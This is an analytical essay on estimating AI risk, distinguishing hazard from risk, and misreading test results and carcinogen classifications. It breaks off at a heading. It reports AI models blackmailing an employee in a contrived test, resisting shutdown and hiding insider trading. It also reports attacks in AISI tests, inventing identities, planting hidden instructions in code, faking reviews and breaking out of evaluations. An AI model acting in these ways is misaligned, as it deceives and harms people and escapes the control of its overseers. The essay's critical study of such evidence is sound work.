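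Their method therefore starts from a list of a system's aspects: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors check each aspect for hazards, which makes them less likely to consider only the well-known ones. They look for harm from the system's competence as well as its incompetence. Then they trace the paths from the system to harm in society, working forwards from its abilities and backwards from the harm.

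Where there is little data, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for a broad probability band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, instead of a precise figure. Assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Bands reflect the uncertainty better than a figure like 3.7%, but they widen quickly when combined. If the annual probability of an accident is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the damage is between $1 million and $10 million, the expected loss is between $1,000 and $100,000 a year. That may be enough to rank the accident below one with an expected loss of $5 million a year, but not to rank it against one with an expected loss of $20,000.

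#### Modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and produced figures in dollars. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated four factors:

*Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success*

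In an invented example, a hundred gangs each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for a total loss of $1 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the total rises to about $5.1 million, because the increases multiply (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06). A study of success rates alone would find an increase of only 50%.

To estimate *P(success)*, they split each attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US organisation MITRE. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Experts estimated the chance that each step would succeed given that the previous one had worked, the same principle as in Carlsmith's chain.

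The researchers first estimated the losses if attackers made little or no use of AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular problems in two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered these questions for one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For all nine attacks, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five different experts. The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation.

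In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected loss. For some attacks, this was mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and for others, mainly because it raised the chance of success or the damage done.

Expected losses fell in the other two models, which covered espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason is that the language model predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other reason seems to be an artefact of the method. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. A reader who saw only the final figures could easily mistake the fall for evidence that AI protects large companies.

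The human experts and the language model both estimated one of the attacks, so their figures can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by about 6% on average. The model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as high. Nobody knows the true figures, so the comparison does not show which estimates were right. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

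They argue that the figures are still worth publishing because specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. This seems right, provided that people who quote the figures include the caveats. The models may also be useful for comparisons even if the dollar amounts are wrong. If two models give different estimates of the annual damage, but protecting backups reduces it more than training staff does in both, a company can be somewhat more confident about where to start.

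#### What the models still lack

Jackson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the cyberattack models, held a workshop with 22 experts to identify the main gaps. One is the assumption that the inputs are independent, which they call "rarely justified". For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from antivirus programs.

Dependence between steps can change a risk estimate greatly. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker with AI help has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But if half of attackers have a model that can complete every step and the other half have one that can complete none, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, even though the success rate for each step is still 50%. The conditional estimates that Murray and colleagues collected are meant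 to account for this dependence, but they rely on experts considering it fully. Modelling the dependence between each pair of inputs separately soon becomes impractical, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

The nine scenarios also cannot include every possible cyberattack, so their total is best read as a lower bound. That may be enough to decide which defence to improve first, but not to declare an AI model safe, because the omitted scenarios could be the dangerous ones. Most of the risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

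Risk is easier to estimate in cybersecurity, because companies suffer attacks every day and researchers share a catalogue of attack methods called ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for chemical and biological weapons or for loss of control over AI. Anyone modelling an AI-assisted biological attack therefore has to decide what the steps are before making estimates for them, and two teams that choose different steps could produce figures that can't be compared.

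Language models could supply estimates cheaply where experts are scarce, but this is circular because the models are similar to the systems being assessed. A model that had learned to make AI look safe could underestimate the risks. Having human experts estimate a sample of the same inputs would help detect this, although experts often disagree.

The hardest problem is checking whether an estimate is right. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as changing one input at a time to see which ones the result depends on. These checks can reveal that a model is unstable, but a model that passes them may still be inaccurate.

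The company with the coding agent can check its estimate against its actual losses. An expected loss of $100 a day amounts to three or four $10,000 losses a year, so a year with twelve would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. Carlsmith's 5% can't be tested this way, though the earlier premises in his argument are easier to check, since people can observe whether companies have strong incentives to build AI agents that plan, and whether those agents seek power in ways nobody intended.

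## Mistakes to look for in AI debates

Most public arguments about AI don't include estimates like those in the previous section. People usually go straight from a test result, a news story or an analogy to a conclusion about how dangerous AI is. They tend to leave out the same steps, whether or not they worry about AI.

### Treating a demonstration as a high risk

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a set of experiments titled *Agentic Misalignment*. In the best known experiment, an AI model played an assistant pursuing an objective for a fictional company. It learned from an email that an employee who might get in the way was having an affair with a colleague, and it used this to blackmail the employee.

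This supports the claim that a hazard exists, since a model with access to company email can recognise that a secret gives it leverage and use that leverage. It doesn't show that office assistants are *likely* to blackmail people. Hendrycks warns in his textbook that demonstrating a potentially catastrophic hazard does not necessarily mean the risk is high.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticise this and similar experiments in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They note that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore reveals little about what a model would do in a less contrived situation.

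Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. The dessert experiment would have the same structure, but nobody would see a danger to humanity if the model wavered between the two.

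The chimp in their title refers to research in the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach apes sign language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and stories like this persuaded many people that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI scheming similarly relies on anecdotes. One popular story is that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

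Contrived experiments are still useful, because a single case is enough to refute the claim that models never do such things. In another experiment, a model traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. The researchers called their result an "existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that scheming may be possible and that they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

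Some newer evidence does not depend on role-play. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several incidents, including a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had broken out of an OpenAI security evaluation. Such incidents are much better evidence that AI agents hack real systems without permission than a fictional scenario could be, but they are not evidence about blackmail.

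A good way to notice this mistake is to compare the verbs in the evidence and the conclusion. The evidence is usually that a model "can" or "did" do something, while the conclusion is that models "will" do it. It also helps to ask what else the model could have done, and whether the researchers ran a version without the pressure. A more careful claim about the blackmail experiment would be: "A model used an employee's secret for blackmail when it was under strong pressure and had no other way to reach its goal. The experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary office work."

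### Reading a test rate as a real-world probability

A percentage measured in a test applies only to the conditions of that test, though it is easier to mistake for a general probability than an anecdote is. In September 2026 AISI reported tests it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. In 29.2% of runs of a simulated security test, Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* on software outside the test's scope, meaning it planted malicious code in software other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

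The test differed from ordinary use in several ways, so it would be wrong to conclude that Astra has a 29% chance of attacking somebody's software whenever a customer uses it.

| AISI's test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| The classifiers that should block cyberattacks were off | OpenAI's standard safeguards are on |
| The task was a security test | Most tasks have nothing to do with hacking |
| An automated reply told the model to use its best judgement | A person may be there to refuse permission |
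| The internet was simulated | Real developers may notice an attack |

The automated reply may have had a large effect on the results. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model did. It sometimes took the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A user who answered "no" might have prevented some attacks, but the test can't show how many.

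Some invented figures show what a real-world estimate would need. Suppose one task in 1,000 puts the model in a situation like AISI's, the model attacks in 29.2% of those, and the safeguards miss 5% of the attacks. The chance of an attack getting through is then:

*0.001 × 0.292 × 0.05 = 0.0000146*

This is about 1 in 68,000 tasks, far below 29%. But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, about 15 attacks would get through daily. If only one task in a million resembled the test, about one attack would get through every ten weeks. The measured rate is the same in both cases, so the number of successful attacks depends almost entirely on figures that AISI's test was not designed to provide.

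Even the 29.2% figure could be inaccurate. AISI's main caveat was that the model may have behaved differently after it detected signs of a simulation. It might have attacked more freely because the setting seemed unreal, or held back because it seemed like a test. AISI said only that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation.

AISI does have some evidence from the live internet, acquired by accident. It ran seven models on simulated networks and later found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, explains that AISI had told the agents which networks were in scope but had not specified how they could use the internet. According to the programmer Willison, one agent submitted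 code with hidden instructions to a software project, then had a second agent pretend to have reviewed it. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

Submitting malicious code to a stranger's project is still an unauthorised effect, so this was an incident. It also shows that models can misbehave outside simulations. But 10 in 122, or about 8%, is not a real-world probability, because AISI had again switched off the models' cyber classifiers and asked them to attack something.

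Headlines often leave out the conditions of a test. AISI put the words "in simulations" in the title of its post on Astra. Help Net Security left them out of its headline and added that the model attacked "despite being told not to", though its article explains the set-up clearly. But the 29.2% figure seems to come from before AISI tightened its instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. With the stricter wording, Astra completed attacks only occasionally.

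When a claim includes a rate, readers can check what it is a percentage of. Here, 29.2% is the share of runs of a simulated security test. An accurate version would be: "With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs of AISI's simulated security test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%."

### Inferring danger from what a model knows

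An AI model may answer difficult questions about viruses as well as a specialist does, but this does not show that anyone with access to the model could make a dangerous virus. A person who has read a good description of a laboratory technique may still contaminate the samples, misjudge a step or fail to notice that something has gone wrong.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and others with only the internet. In the group with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Help from the models did not clearly improve what the novices could do.

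Some readers may take this as proof that AI gives novices no help, which would also be a mistake. The trial had 153 participants, so the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a rough 95% range for the effect of AI help:

*−1.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ −1.4 ± 7.5 percentage points*

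The formula is not very reliable with so few successes, but it shows roughly how large the uncertainty is. AI help could have lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points or raised it by about six, nearly doubling it. The models also date from mid-2025, and a trial of novices is weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

In cybersecurity, tests now measure what models can do as well as what they know. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run. The network had strong defences, and its designers had not planted a way in. Without human help, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Mathur's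 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

This is strong evidence of capability beyond reciting textbooks. It does not show how much more damage criminals could do with the models, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The simulated company also had no security staff watching for intruders, and a mistake in its router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI says that real attackers would have to get past a model's safeguards, find an initial way in, and avoid or outpace any security team. Mathur comments that these barriers may not meaningfully stop an attack, which could be true, but he gives no evidence for it.

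The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was more careful. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results were neither proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and urged organisations to fix their weaknesses quickly.

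Readers can spot this mistake by checking who or what did the work in the study. An exam tests the model alone, Zero Energy tested a model acting by itself, and the biology trial tested people using a model. Someone who wants to know whether AI makes beginners more dangerous needs the last kind of study. Based on the evidence from Hong and colleagues, they could say that models from mid-2025 did not detectably help novices complete the trial's laboratory tasks, but that the trial was too small to rule out a large effect and newer models may do better.

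### Dismissing a hazard because its probability is unknown

Some critics of alarmist claims make the opposite mistake. They point out that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and then treat one as very unlikely.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a much better case than this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, although parts of it depend on the same step. They were responding to a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe out humanity, but consider it extremely unlikely.

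Their main reason is that AI systems depend on people to mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. A superintelligent system would presumably keep people alive for this reason, at least until the whole supply chain could run without them. Automating that chain would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger and intervene. An AI system could also kill large numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction, but only if it controlled them, so governments would have a checkpoint there too.

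They also argue that attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and a law written with superintelligence in mind could get in the way of others. For example, restricting the open release of models might make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They compare superintelligence to asteroids, which could also end civilisation but receive relatively little money because a large strike is improbable. They reject the argument that extinction is infinitely bad and so outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They are right, because an infinite value breaks the calculation, just as dividing by a zero ability to cope broke the disaster risk equation.

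Their treatment of uncertainty is the weak point. They write that the unknowns "grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further into the future, making it impractical to plan around them. But if the distant future is that hard to predict, nobody can be confident that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely either. The asteroid comparison has a similar problem. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so a government can cite the low rate to justify spending little on them, but there is no comparable record for estimating the risk from superintelligent AI.

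The checkpoints are a better argument, because they give a reason to think the probability is low, at least for now. But they only help if people recognise them and are willing to stop. Each step towards an automated economy could be profitable for the company that takes it, and there may be no step that looks decisive.

Sætra and Danaher (2023) answer this kind of dismissal in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, though they do not address Richards and colleagues in particular. They point out that organisations routinely plan for both unlikely disasters and everyday problems. A chemical company can prepare for a spill this year while planning how to survive without a carbon-intensive business model. Acknowledging a risk does not commit the company to spending a lot on it. It can tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it.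 Sætra and Danaher also cite a 1989 article that warned against both overlooking real existential risks and inventing imaginary ones.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to leave extinction off the list. It is less effective against Richards and colleagues, who think some research on extinction is worthwhile and object only to making it a global priority. Sætra and Danaher's diagram places runaway AI under low likelihood and very high impact, but they call the placement tentative and do not derive it from evidence. They show that uncertain risks can be managed alongside familiar ones, but not how much effort each should get.

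Words like "speculative" and "hypothetical" are a warning sign when they appear in place of a probability. One test is to reverse the conclusion. Most people would reject the argument "nobody knows how likely this is, so it must be likely", and concluding "unlikely" from the same premise is no better. Richards and colleagues could make their case without inferring that the risk is low because its probability is unknown: "We don't know the probability of extinction from AI. We think it is low while AI systems depend on human labour, and we would reconsider if mines, chip factories and power stations began to run without people."

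### Answering different questions

Some AI disputes last for years because the two sides are answering different questions. In 2019 several AI researchers argued on Facebook about whether intelligent machines would seek power. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Stuart Russell replied with a version of his example of a coffee-fetching robot, whose best plan includes disabling anyone who might switch it off. LeCun answered that people would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards.

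Both could be right. Russell was making a claim about a hazard, namely what follows if a machine has a certain objective, while LeCun was making a claim about how likely people are to build such a machine. Neither repeating the coffee example nor expressing confidence in engineers addresses the other side's claim. They might make progress by debating whether competent developers can write safeguards that work for a very capable system, given how often simpler systems have found loopholes in their objectives.

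The argument over the 2023 extinction statement was even more confused. The signatories made a claim about how important a risk was, but several of the critics whom Sætra and Danaher quote responded with claims about something else. Mark Riedl, for example, said that research funding and attention are limited, while Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference". Someone could agree with both claims and still think that extinction is a serious risk. Bryson also called existential risk a "fantasy", which does answer the signatories directly, and they could ask her to defend it.

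Sætra and Danaher suggest evaluating a risk separately from the politics of discussing it. This would help, but they admit that it won't satisfy everyone. Some critics think that choosing which risks to measure is already political, and some believe that people who talk about existential risk have a hidden agenda. These critics are unlikely to work with the other side to estimate probabilities.

In a 2026 example, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But AISI found that Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

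These findings can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a company gives each model 10,000 tasks, of which 9,990 are ordinary coding and 10 are security tests like AISI's. The rates for security tests come from AISI, but those for ordinary coding are invented.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in ordinary coding | 1% of 9,990, or about 100 cases | 0.5% of 9,990, or about 50 cases |
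| Attacks in security tests | 6.3% of 10, or about 0.6 cases | 29.2% of 10, or about 3 cases |
| Total | About 101 cases | About 53 cases |

Astra misbehaves about half as often overall, but it is much worse in the security tests. Which model is riskier depends on how severe each kind of case is. If the ordinary cases are files that the agent deleted without permission, one successful attack on widely used software could easily do more harm than all of them combined. OpenAI also acknowledges that its results are limited because models may recognise that they are being evaluated.

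When two experts seem to contradict each other, writing down the question each is answering helps show whether one person could consistently accept both answers. In Astra's case, one person could consistently say, "Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, but completed more out-of-scope attacks than Sol in AISI's simulated security tests."

### Lists that mix causes, events and harms

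Lists of AI dangers often present a cause, the event it leads to and the resulting harm as three separate dangers. Even a textbook chapter that defines its terms carefully can mix them up. Hendrycks introduces proxy gaming as an "example hazard", calls it a risk in the next sentence, and a few lines later says that "we can tackle this threat" in many ways, the first of which is to reduce exposure to "this proxy gaming hazard". Later in the chapter he uses a bow tie diagram, which has an accident at its centre, measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the damage on the right. He puts proxy gaming at the centre, which makes it the event.

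This does little damage in the textbook, because the measures he recommends (better monitoring, more accurate proxies and less power for the AI system) would all help whatever one calls the problem. But the word "threat" could mislead a reader who remembers how he defined it, since a system can game a proxy without ill intent. A clearer version might read: "A system with a flawed proxy can be a hazard. If it games the proxy, people may come to harm, and the risk depends on how often that happens and how bad the harm is."

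The problem is more serious in a *taxonomy*, a classification that other people use to count or compare dangers. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, criticise several taxonomies. They write for AIAAIC, an organisation with its own taxonomy of AI harms. They say a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. If so, their complaint is justified, because an inadequate fail-safe makes harm more likely but does not hurt anyone until something else goes wrong.

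They also object that a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as a type of harm, next to monetary loss and damage to reputation. This objection is only partly convincing. A breach is an event and the lost money is one of its results, so listing both can count the same loss twice. But a breach that exposes people's medical records can harm them immediately by violating their privacy, even if nobody loses money. Critch and Russell's main categories also sort scenarios by who is responsible and whether anyone intended the outcome, so the fault would be in the examples and not in the whole scheme.

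They also complain that a Google DeepMind paper on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. That may not matter in a paper that only describes what might go wrong, but it becomes a problem if readers assume that somebody has estimated how likely each harm is. They say the International AI Safety Report described AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards, mistaking a list of results for a list of sources.

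Pownall and Kanayama introduce some confusion of their own. They define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred. But a risk may never lead to damage, which is why it needs a probability, and it makes sense to talk about future harms. They add that a hazard is usually defined as "a form of future threat". But worn brakes are a hazard today, and they aren't a threat in the sense that involves intent. Pownall and Kanayama's underlying concern is still reasonable. A company can talk about the "risks" of its hiring software to avoid admitting that the software has already turned away qualified applicants. Calling those rejections an incident would make the admission harder to avoid.

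A long list of hazards and harms does not measure how dangerous a system is, even when every entry is in the right category. Khlaaf criticises attempts to collect every possible hazard and harm from machine-learning models because they do not show how the harms apply to a particular system or how likely those harms are. A list of 40 entries therefore does not indicate twice as much danger as a list of 20. The longer list may describe fewer separate scenarios, or its author may just have been more thorough.

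A quick check is to put "which can lead to" between two entries. "Biased training data, *which can lead to* unfair hiring decisions, *which can lead to* lost income" makes sense, so the three entries are parts of one scenario. The simplest fix is to give each part its own column, as in these invented examples.

| Cause | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital rewards its queueing program for a short average wait | The program puts an urgent patient behind several quick appointments | The patient's appendix bursts |
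| A warehouse robot has no fail-safe | The robot keeps moving after its sensor breaks | A worker's arm is crushed |
| An AI assistant follows instructions from any email | An attacker has it forward a customer database | Customers lose money to fraud |

An assessor can then estimate one probability and one severity for each row. If the hospital's row listed only "bad incentives, delayed treatment, burst appendix", a colleague might enter three sets of figures for the same patient.

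## Whether the confusion changes what people believe

A badly worded argument may not mislead anyone, because readers may ignore it or already know what the writer meant. The best place to look for an effect on beliefs is cancer research, where experts have published formal statements about hazards for about half a century and critics have long complained that the public mistakes them for statements about risk.

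### Carcinogens and processed meat

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), assesses whether chemicals, foods, radiation and other agents can cause cancer in people. Group 1 is for agents that can, Group 2A for those that probably can and Group 2B for those that possibly can. Group 3 is for agents that can't be classified on the available evidence, and Group 4 is for those that probably don't cause cancer.

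The groups reflect how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Suppose experts are certain that substance A causes cancer in one in a million users, and think there is a 50% chance that substance B causes it in one in a hundred. A belongs in Group 1 and B in a lower group, even though B's expected harm is 5,000 times as great. A Group 1 classification therefore means that experts are confident a hazard exists. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how potent the agent is and how much of it people encounter.

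IARC's own wording has not always kept hazard and risk distinct. The 2017 article *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* classes IARC's work as hazard identification, but quotes the title of IARC's series as "Monographs on the evaluation of carcinogenic *risks* to humans". The article also warns, from its author's experience, that the difference between the two words is not obvious even to scientists.

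The best-known case dates from 26 October 2015, when IARC announced that 22 experts from 10 countries had put red meat in Group 2A (reproduced in UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat*, 2015). They put processed meat, such as bacon and hot dogs, in Group 1, alongside tobacco smoking and asbestos. Kurt Straif, who ran the classification programme, said in an IARC statement (2015) that the Group 1 classification rested mainly on strong evidence that processed meat causes colorectal cancer.

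Straif told Euronews (2015) that the cancer became about 17% more common for each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily. Pulse Ghana gave the figure as 18% and described the portion as about one hot dog. For red meat, Straif gave about the same increase for each 100 grams. Red meat therefore looks about half as potent per gram, but it is in a lower group because the evidence against it is weaker.

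The 17% is a relative increase, so its effect depends on how common the cancer already is. If 50 in 1,000 people who eat no processed meat develop colorectal cancer during their lives (a round number for illustration), a 17% increase means eight or nine extra cases per 1,000 people who eat a hot dog every day. If the starting figure were 5 in 1,000, the same increase would add less than one case.

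IARC's Dana Loomis told Euronews that the risk from smoking was about ten times that from processed meat. Pulse Ghana told readers that the classification did not make processed meat as bad as smoking. Tim Key, an epidemiologist speaking for Cancer Research UK (2015), said the same day that nobody needed to stop eating meat altogether, though people who ate a lot might want to cut down. WHO's *Cancer* capitalized "NOT" in a set of questions and answers when explaining that members of the same group are not equally dangerous.

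People can also make the opposite mistake and take "less dangerous than tobacco" to mean "harmless". *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, responds to media reports, particularly from the meat industry, that promoted red meat as part of a balanced diet. Harvard's nutritionists answered that the healthiest diet would probably contain little red meat.

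These corrections suggest that experts expected people to confuse the evidence with the size of the risk. They don't show how many people did, or whether anyone ate differently as a result.

#### Whether the classification is to blame

Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, blame the classification scheme itself. Processed meat and mustard gas are both in Group 1, so they ask whether people should avoid processed meat as strictly as mustard gas, or treat mustard gas as acceptable in moderation. Some of the same critics later wrote that the potency of chemicals in a single category can differ by a factor of up to ten million.

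They trace the scheme to a mid-twentieth-century belief that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Researchers tested chemicals by giving rodents the highest dose they could tolerate for most of their lives. About half of all the chemicals tested, including natural ones, produced more tumours, so labelling a chemical a carcinogen on this basis gives people little help in deciding what to avoid. About 60% of the medicines tested also produced more tumours, although regulators consider them safe for people.

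Boobis and colleagues say the classification began as a warning meant to prompt a fuller assessment. They argue that in practice nobody ever withdraws the warning, and that some authorities act on it without doing the assessment. They blame this for health scares, wasted money and the loss of useful products. One of the ten authors works for Syngenta, a pesticide maker with an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

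Loomis and WHO defended IARC by saying that its groups were never meant to show the level of risk. IARC identifies hazards and leaves others to estimate how much harm they do. On this view, anyone who skips that estimate is at fault. Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* points out that Boobis and colleagues accept that the scheme may be useful for poorly tested chemicals and for lifestyle factors, but don't say who should decide when a chemical has been tested enough. The exception for lifestyle factors seems to cover their most memorable example, since eating bacon is presumably one.

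IARC is right about what its groups mean, and toxicologists who know this aren't misled. But if the agency has to explain after an announcement that bacon isn't as bad as cigarettes, the group number alone is a poor way to inform the public. Researchers can test whether the number causes health scares by studying what readers believe.

### Experiments on readers

*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 review for the European Food Safety Authority, describes the closest experiment, by Frederik Freudenstein and colleagues. Participants read a short text about mobile phones, framed as either identifying a hazard or assessing a risk. Most thought they had read a risk assessment, whichever text they were given.

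One possible reason is that the hazard text often used the word "risk", which made it ambiguous and the participants' reading of it sensible. Another is that people treat any hazard as a risk by rule of thumb. When they read that phones are "possibly carcinogenic", they conclude that phones cause cancer, however little they use them. The experiment may be better evidence that readers don't notice the framing than that framing can strongly affect how risky something seems, which is what the review cites it for. If so, a writer who carefully chooses "hazard" over "risk" can't count on readers noticing the difference.

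Professionals mix up the words as well. The same review reports a study by Oyarzabal and Rowe of people from the food industry taking classes on hazard control. Before the training, fewer than a third defined hazard and risk correctly. Afterwards they rated their understanding as better, but someone can learn two definitions without getting better at judging a particular danger.

*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) reports three related experiments with students at German universities. The experiments varied whether a text admitted uncertainty about the hazard, the size of the risk or the protection against it, and whether it explained the reasons for the uncertainty. The students rated each text on seven-point scales. The experiments did not compare a hazard statement with a risk assessment.

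| Subject of the text | Students | Version without uncertainty | Version with uncertainty | Statistically clear effects of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hazard | 109 | Phone radiation can cause headaches | It probably does, but nobody has proved it | Text seemed less clear; more doubt about the experts' competence |
| How large the risk is | 113 | 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide | Between 100 and 2,400 cases | None |
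| Whether protection is adequate | 122 | Exposure limits protect against proven risks | They may not protect against unproven long-term harm | More fear |

In the first experiment, the uncertainty accounted for about 13% of the variation in how clear students found the text and 9% of the variation in their doubts about the experts. In the third, it accounted for about 4% of the variation in fear. Explaining the uncertainty had little effect, except that it made the text about protection harder to understand.

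The first experiment did not find a clear effect on how large the risk seemed. Students who read that phones can cause headaches rated it at about 3.8 on average, and those who read that phones probably do rated it at about 3.6. Assuming groups of equal size, a rough 95% range for the difference is:

*0.27 ± 1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/54 + 1/55) ≈ 0.27 ± 0.56*

where 1.5 is the typical spread of the ratings. The uncertainty could therefore have lowered the perceived risk by about 0.8 points or raised it by about 0.3. An effect of 0.8 points would matter, so the experiment doesn't show that readers ignore the strength of the evidence.

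The second experiment gives less reason to hope that numbers will clear up the confusion. The lowest estimate was a twenty-fourth of the highest, yet students who saw both did not rate the risk clearly lower than students who saw only the highest. Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that people may pay most attention to the worst case.

These experiments support the claim that people often fail to distinguish a hazard from a risk. They are much weaker evidence that changing the words would change what people believe. They also mostly concern phones and power lines, and many of the students probably already had opinions about those.

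### How much of the disagreement about AI is verbal

No known experiment has directly tested hazard and risk wording for AI, but one would not be hard to design. Some readers could learn only that an AI model blackmailed an employee in a test, while others also learned how much pressure the researchers had put on it. Both groups would then estimate how often an ordinary AI office assistant would do the same. If the effect were as small as the 0.27 points among Wiedemann's students, researchers would need about 480 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

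Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from studies of why people disagree. Some of the disagreement is certainly about what words mean. People in AI safety often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but they define doom differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as the usual meanings. Suppose two people both think there is a 4% chance that AI causes extinction and a further 16% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity without killing everyone. The one who counts only extinction as doom answers 4%, and the one who counts both outcomes answers 20%. A shared definition would show them that they agree completely.

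#### People who understood each other

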